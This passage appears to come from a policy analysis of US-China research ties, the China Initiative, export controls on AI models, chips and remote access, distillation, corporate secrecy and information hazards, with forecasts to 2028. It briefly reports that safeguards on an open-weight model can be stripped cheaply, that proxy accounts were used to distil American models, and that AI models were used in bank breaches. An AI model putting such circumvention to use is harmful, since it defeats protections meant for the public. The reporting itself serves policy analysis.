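Flynn and colleagues found no significant drop in the output of Chinese researchers who had relied on American science by citing American papers, which they could still read. Aghion and colleagues, whose findings seem to contradict this, studied researchers who had worked with American co-authors, who were harder to replace. The data used by Flynn and colleagues also stop in 2019, too early to show much of the damage to projects that take years.

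The study period ends too early for the pandemic to explain the results, but the changes began in 2016, two years before the China Initiative and the NIH letters. Flynn and colleagues conclude that perceived hostility had a larger effect than formal rules, noting that doctoral enrolment fell more in Republican-leaning states. The timing also weakens this account somewhat, because students who started in autumn 2016 had usually applied the previous winter, before Trump had won the Republican nomination.

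Scientists have described the fear directly in surveys. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, collected answers from 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Do not feel safe as an academic researcher | 72% |
| Worry about collaborating with China | 65% |
| Have thought about leaving the United States | 61% |
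| Want to avoid applying for federal grants (among those who have had one) | 45% |
| Want to contribute to American leadership in science | 89% |

The respondents were volunteers recruited for an advocacy group founded after Gang Chen's arrest, and Xie and colleagues warn that the survey therefore probably exaggerates the harm. Also, far more people have thought about leaving than will ever leave. The same team used the addresses on 2.3 million papers to track scientists who moved back to China, and found that their number had been rising steadily since long before 2018. It rose faster afterwards in most fields but remained very small relative to the number who stayed.

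In a separate 2021 survey, 16% of American scientists who had recently done research involving China reported ending or suspending a collaboration early or unexpectedly, according to Aghion and colleagues. Of those, 61% said they wanted to distance themselves from Chinese colleagues because of the China Initiative. These answers are more direct evidence of motives than any count of papers, though they are self-reported.

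### Why the fall is hard to attribute

China kept its borders largely closed from March 2020 until January 2023. This disrupted collaboration with China more than with most other countries, so comparing scientists who had Chinese partners with those who had other foreign partners does not fully remove the effect of the pandemic. Jia and colleagues respond that the decline they found began in 2019 and was larger in fields that depended more on NIH money. Both points support their case, but one year before the pandemic is a short period for research that takes several years to publish.

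The United States also tightened visa rules at nearly the same time. In May 2020 President Trump barred graduate students and researchers linked to Chinese institutions that support the military from entering the country, and by September the State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas. A scientist whose student could not enter might publish less with China even if disclosure rules never worried her.

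The Chinese government also changed its policy in 2020, when it stopped encouraging academics to publish in international journals. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, reports that China's five-year plan for 2016 to 2020 had a separate programme for international scientific cooperation, but the next two plans did not. The institute cautions that this does not mean cooperation had become unimportant.

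Chinese scientists also need foreign partners less than they used to. Agarwal reports in *U.S. Strengths in Science Persist, But China's Momentum Is Growing* that China spent about $1.03 trillion on research and development in 2024, adjusted for prices, which was more than the United States spent. A chemist in Hefei who once needed a California laboratory for an experiment may now have better equipment at home.

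In AI, the separation may be older than any of these policies. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, compared three decades of links between countries with what chance would produce. They found that American and Chinese researchers had long been moving apart in both collaboration and citations. The split that Zhang and colleagues describe coincides with the 2022 chip controls, but the timing is weak evidence that the controls caused it, because the trend had already begun.

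The best evidence for a specifically American cause is a comparison between countries. Clarivate reports that China's joint work with Britain, Germany and Australia dipped in 2021 and 2022 and then recovered, while its work with the United States and Canada did not recover. Political tension can explain this difference more easily than the pandemic or China's growing capacity, which affected all five relationships. But the comparison cannot separate the effects of disclosure forms from those of visa refusals, arrests or speeches.

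### The security case

Some scientists have passed protected knowledge to China. In 2008 a jury convicted John Reece Roth, a retired University of Tennessee professor, of export offences for letting graduate students from China and Iran work with controlled data from an Air Force drone project. In 2021 a court sentenced Yi-Chi Shih, who taught part-time at UCLA, to more than five years in prison for a scheme to send chips with military uses to China.

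The China Initiative also produced convictions for theft from a research laboratory. Yu Zhou and Li Chen, a married couple who worked at a children's hospital in Ohio, pleaded guilty in 2020 to conspiring to steal trade secrets about exosomes, tiny particles that cells release and that can help doctors diagnose disease. They had set up a company in China to sell the technology and received benefits from Chinese government agencies.

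Prosecutors won these cases under export and trade-secret laws that existed before NSPM-33. Supporters of disclosure rules can fairly reply that prosecution comes after the knowledge has been transferred, while an agency that knows about a second laboratory or a payment from a foreign government can ask questions before it awards a grant. They have in mind cases like that of Song Guo Zheng, an Ohio State University professor who hid his Chinese posts and funding while using about $4 million in NIH grants. In 2021 a court sentenced him to 37 months in prison. His crime was lying to the NIH, and his research was of a kind that scientists ordinarily publish.

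The stronger argument for the newest rules is that even legal collaboration can help China's defence research. In 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party identified about 1,400 papers that acknowledged Pentagon funding and had Chinese partners, and said that more than half involved organisations linked to China's defence research. The papers were all public, but a co-author also learns unpublished details, such as which approaches failed and how to run the equipment. Quaggin reports that John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, called the NSF's ban "commendable and commonsense". A government can reasonably refuse to pay for training a rival's weapons laboratories. But large Chinese universities do both military and civilian research, so a ban on a whole university also blocks joint research on cancer.

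Critics say that the enforcement found too little espionage to justify the damage it did. *The China Initiative must end* (Thorp, 2022), by the editor of the *Science* journals, said the enforcement had turned up "very little, if any evidence" that trade secrets had gone to China. This understates cases such as the one in Ohio, but it fairly describes most of the prosecutions of academics. The measured harm was largely to open research. Jia and colleagues found declines across most institutions and fields of life science, including those with no obvious connection to national security.

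The largest claims on both sides rest on much less evidence than the studies of funding and publications. Simon (2026), in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, argues that the United States will lose scientific capacity unless it invests heavily to replace the students and collaborators it drives away. This is a forecast, but a plausible one, since students from China earned 17% of American science and engineering doctorates in 2020 and about 87% of such graduates have stayed in the country.

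The security benefit is harder still to measure, because prevented transfers leave no record. In October 2026 the Pentagon announced that certain universities had "fully mitigated" their relationships with institutions on the 1286 list, according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop discriminatory measures against Chinese research institutions* (2026). China's commerce ministry said that the United States was forcing its universities to take sides. The announcement does not show whether the Chinese military had gained useful knowledge through any of these relationships, though the universities may well have dealt with every one that officials identified.

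## Whether further controls on information are likely

Governments keep proposing controls on information, although they can rarely show what the existing ones have prevented. The argument that such controls will spread rests on four claims:

1. More of a technology's military value now lies in information that people can copy.
2. Governments believe this.
3. The law lets them act, or legislators can change it.
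4. A government can enforce a control on information.

Officials sometimes impose controls they cannot enforce, so the fourth claim matters more for how long a control lasts than for whether they impose it.

### How much military value can be copied

The best evidence comes from hacking. In a November report on Chinese AI models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China discuss the latest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese developer on the Entity List. In September an American developer reported that this model could build complete cyber exploits by itself about as well as Mythos Preview, which was considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone who downloads Zhipu's model can remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing. The committees also describe breaches that autumn at several large South Korean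 banks and other financial institutions, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

But many weapons depend on skills and equipment that nobody can download. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that designing nuclear weapons takes judgement that people acquire through practice and cannot fully write down. Chip-making is similar. Chinese companies have come much closer to American ones in AI models than in the machines that make advanced chips. The claim is therefore strong for hacking, where the weapon is software, and weaker for most military hardware.

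### What governments believe

American officials worry about abilities that others can copy. In July 2026 a senior White House official accused Moonshot AI of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). The two House committees compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to replace. They consider models harder to remove, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without saying where it came from. China's draft controls on AI technology suggest that its government has similar worries.

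The same worry can lead a government to encourage publication. The committees found that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight model at the price customers want, and they made "Build the American Alternative" their first recommendation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou 2026) describes an American response that combines technical defences, bans on government purchases and support for domestic competitors. By mid-October the government had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List for distillation.

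American controls on computing have expanded since 2022, though "in fits and starts", as Morrison Foerster puts it. Controls on information itself have been much less consistent. The Trump administration removed the control on model weights and withdrew its order against Anthropic's models after 18 days.

### Legal powers and pending bills

BIS could act again without a new law. It could send another is-informed letter, and Mayer Brown warns that the reasoning in the June letter could apply to any company selling AI services online, especially tools that find software flaws. BIS could also add model weights to 0Y521, the temporary part of its control list, probably under 0E521, the code for technology. It has not announced such an entry for AI models, and published weights would still be exempt.

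The Remote Access Security Act might settle whether using a model over the internet is an export. According to Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*, the bill would extend export controls to a foreign person's use of a network connection to access an item under American jurisdiction. If a model's weights are such an item, a user in Berlin who sends questions to an American server is arguably accessing them.

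The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* records that the House passed the bill 369 to 22. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, which already had a companion bill. PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* also lists the House bill as in committee.

Three other bills have moved faster. On 3 December the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, backed adding them to the annual defence bill, his first show of support according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), Scott's approval was the last one needed, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

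| Measure | What it would do | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act | Let BIS license remote access to controlled items | Passed the House on 12 January 2026; in a Senate committee |
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad, and give Congress 30 days to block other licences | Leaders agreed to add it to the defence bill |
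| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory checks for exported AI chips | Leaders agreed to add it to the defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Restrict the sale and servicing of chip-making equipment, with 150 days for allies to match the rules | Leaders agreed to add it to the defence bill |
| Cloud Security Act | Let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department | Introduced on 26 June 2026 |
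| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Act against foreign companies that distil American models | Not passed by mid-November 2026 |

The bills closest to becoming law mostly concern hardware. The AI Overwatch Act's remote-access provision covers chips and would put part of BIS's November rule into statute. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* notes that the November rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud services but does not entirely reverse it. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the limit for "significant" computing power and on how BIS totals computing power across linked data centres. The outcome could change how much computing power a Chinese developer can rent, but it will not decide whether BIS can license the use of a model.

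Measures against distillation are at an earlier stage. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an October bill that would have the government advise companies on how to protect themselves. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) argues for the tougher Model Theft Act and for putting the Chinese laboratories involved on the Entity List, to give American developers more time to make their models safe. Listing would make it harder for a laboratory to buy American technology, but Zhipu released its powerful hacking model while on the list.

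Members of Congress have proposed other measures. *US senators target China tech loopholes* (IANS, 2026) reports a package of four bills in August on export controls, tracking China's AI abilities, and technology espionage. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) describes the American AI Security Act, a September bill with mandatory requirements, whereas the June executive order was voluntary.

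The EU seems further from licensing AI models. The European Commission must evaluate the EU's dual-use regulation between September 2026 and September 2028, which could lead to changes, but the Commission does not appear to have proposed adding models to the control list. The EU's AI Act relies mainly on disclosure and does not require developers to get an export licence. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for regulators and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and its developer must test it and report serious incidents.

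The US Constitution is the main legal limit on further controls on information. Academic papers have the strongest protection. According to Lawfare, a district court held in the *Bernstein* encryption case that both the academic paper describing the algorithm and the source code were speech. Courts are much less certain to protect model weights, and a company that only sells access to a model has a different free-speech claim from a scientist who wants to publish.

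### Whether a control can be enforced

The government can enforce a control easily when a few companies hold the information. Anthropic switched off two models within hours of receiving the June letter, and BIS did not have to inspect anything. A company with American offices, staff and customers has too much to lose by disobeying.

Enforcement is much harder once others have the information. The House committees say that tracing altered copies of a model is far harder than locating equipment. Distillation is also difficult to police. According to the committees, federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. Companies can close such accounts, but *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) points out that a developer can also buy other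 people's conversations with a model. The seller may be a legitimate customer, and the developer may never contact the American company.

BIS also has limited resources. Its budget for the 2024 fiscal year was about $191 million, which had to cover licensing and enforcement across every industry it regulates. It can monitor a handful of AI companies much more easily than thousands of laboratories, programmers and cloud customers. This gives officials a reason to control information before its owner releases it.

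### Commercial interests and foreign researchers

Companies that lose sales to export controls have often managed to weaken them. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got Congress to drop an earlier chip measure, the Gain AI Act, from the defence bill. Mills (2026), in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, reports that Nvidia and its rival AMD were lobbying against the new chip provisions in September 2026. By December this opposition seemed weaker. Nvidia had told investors to expect no revenue from China, and at a Senate hearing its chief executive apparently supported a measure that the company had spent $5 million opposing, according to the senator who questioned him.

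AI developers have reasons to push both for and against further controls. They would lose foreign customers under controls on access, but controls on chips and distillation would mainly hurt their Chinese competitors. According to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026), Anthropic urged the government in July to tighten export controls. It had lost its own products to an export control only weeks earlier.

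Foreign governments can also retaliate. Martindale reports that China has threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI models. The threat is credible because the United States lifted its restrictions on chip-design software in 2025 as part of a deal over Chinese rare earths.

American laboratories also depend on foreign researchers. BIS made exceptions for foreign employees of quantum companies, and Commerce later did the same for Anthropic's foreign employees. This dependence mainly limits what officials can ask of employers. It has done less to protect university scientists, who can lose a grant even when no export control applies to their work.

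### Secrecy chosen by companies

Leading AI companies already withhold much of what a government might want to control. They have usually kept their models' weights private and sold access to the models, as Vagle notes. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left the model's size, training data and training method out of the technical report, giving both competition and safety as reasons. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some important papers on generative AI for six months and had made it harder to get approval to publish.

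Large AI developers also appear to be disclosing less about their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) scored them on their disclosures, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from changes in the criteria and in the companies covered, so it does not precisely measure how much any one company changed. Companies still publish plenty of research, particularly on safety, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have described their training methods in detail.

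In November 2026, Anthropic gave an unusually direct reason for withholding evidence about its AI research, saying that publication could speed up other developers. The evidence came from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, although no law required it to. The redaction may have kept useful ideas from competitors, but it also prevented outsiders from checking the most important evidence for METR's conclusion.

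When a company keeps a discovery secret, it can later decide to publish, and it cannot stop a competitor from publishing the same discovery. State control is different because a government can bind every company in its jurisdiction and punish those that disobey. Companies also put technical limits on their customers. Zhou reports that Anthropic stopped users from editing their conversation history with its models, which makes it harder to extract the models' reasoning for distillation.

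A company's own secrecy can make a legal control unnecessary. Suppose a company in San Francisco finds a way to halve the cost of training a model and keeps it secret to stay ahead of competitors. The government would gain nothing by forbidding publication, since the company does not plan to publish.

Secrecy makes a control easier to impose. US export rules exempt published information and fundamental research, but neither exemption covers a method that a company keeps unpublished and proprietary. The Bureau of Industry and Security could require a licence before the company shares the method with its London office, without preventing any scientist from publishing a paper. The government would have only one company to supervise, and that company might even welcome a rule that also bound its competitors.

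### When withholding knowledge helps

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard account of the risk in *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. In his account, detailed data, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence, can be dangerous, but so can a general idea without the details. Drawing attention to something already public can also help an attacker by showing which of many known facts matters most.

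By this account, requiring a licence for a full manuscript deals with only part of the danger. Ron Fouchier had already announced his main bird flu result at a conference, which gave other laboratories the idea, and the argument over his paper then drew far more attention to it. A government that controls a document may also confirm to others that its contents are valuable.

Bostrom treated AI separately in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He expected openness to be mostly beneficial in the short and medium term because it spreads useful technology. He worried that, in the longer term, sharing methods would keep competing developers so close together that none could slow down for safety without falling behind. This is close to Anthropic's reason for its redactions, but a company can also use a larger lead to move faster. Bostrom was much more favourable to openness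 about safety techniques and developers' goals, which suggests judging each kind of information separately.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether publishing research helps attackers or defenders more. The answer depends on whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, whether they could use it, and whether defenders could find a solution and spread it. Computer security researchers generally favour disclosure because a company can often fix a flaw with an update. Shevlane and Dafoe warned against assuming the same of AI research, since some of the weaknesses it exposes have no quick fix.

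Their questions have different answers for different kinds of information:

| Question | A flaw in phone software | A method for making a virus more dangerous | Weights of a model that is good at hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Often, because others look for the same flaws | Perhaps, but it may take years of laboratory work | Soon, if a rival publishes a similar model |
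| Could they use it? | Many could | Few have the skills and equipment | Anyone with enough chips |
| Could defenders respond? | Usually, with an update | Slowly, with vaccines and drugs | Partly, by finding and fixing flaws first |

Withholding a model helps most when its developer has a long lead and defenders use the time well. If the reported comparison between Zhipu's model and Mythos Preview is right, keeping Mythos Preview from the public gave defenders about five months before anyone could download a model with a similar ability to build exploits. That is long enough to fix many serious flaws, but probably not to replace old software in hospitals or power stations. Restricting a method for making a biological virus might give defenders much more time, so the case for restricting some biology papers is stronger than the case for restricting most AI models.

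### How likely each kind of control is

No one seems to have surveyed experts on how likely these controls are, so the estimates below are based on past cases and pending proposals. They cover the period through the end of 2028.

**Model access.** Tighter American limits on renting computing power to Chinese companies are very likely, because BIS already has a rule and Congress is about to add to it. A standing rule on access to the most capable American models is somewhat more likely than not, if it applies only to certain countries or to customers who seem to be distilling those models. The House has voted overwhelmingly for broader power to control remote access, and companies already control their customers' accounts. Another order barring every foreign user is unlikely, since the first also shut out Americans and lasted less than three weeks.

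A new American licence requirement for the unpublished weights of leading models is about as likely as not. It would be fairly easy to enforce, and companies already guard these files, but BIS has only just removed its previous control. China will probably finish its own version of the requirement first. An American licence requirement for publishing open weights is unlikely. It would face a constitutional challenge and opposition from much of the industry, and it would leave users with Chinese models. A serious attack that investigators traced to an open American model could quickly make such a requirement more likely.

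The United States is very unlikely to require licenses for scientific papers in general, because its export law exempts published research and courts would probably protect it. A government somewhere is likely to require a license for a paper in an isolated case, most probably in biology. European exemptions are narrow enough to allow another case like Fouchier's, and the Chinese draft could lead to one if officials apply it strictly to manuscripts. In AI, companies' own secrecy will probably keep far more results unpublished than export law will.

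Further restrictions on who may join or fund research are almost certain. Governments can impose them through grants and visas, where the exemption for published research does not apply, and American agencies were already adding them in 2026. The White House's proposed ban on using federal grants for bilateral work with China has drawn criticism and may still fail or be narrowed. Strict limits on foreign employees at private AI and quantum companies are less likely, because the companies would lose staff they cannot easily replace.
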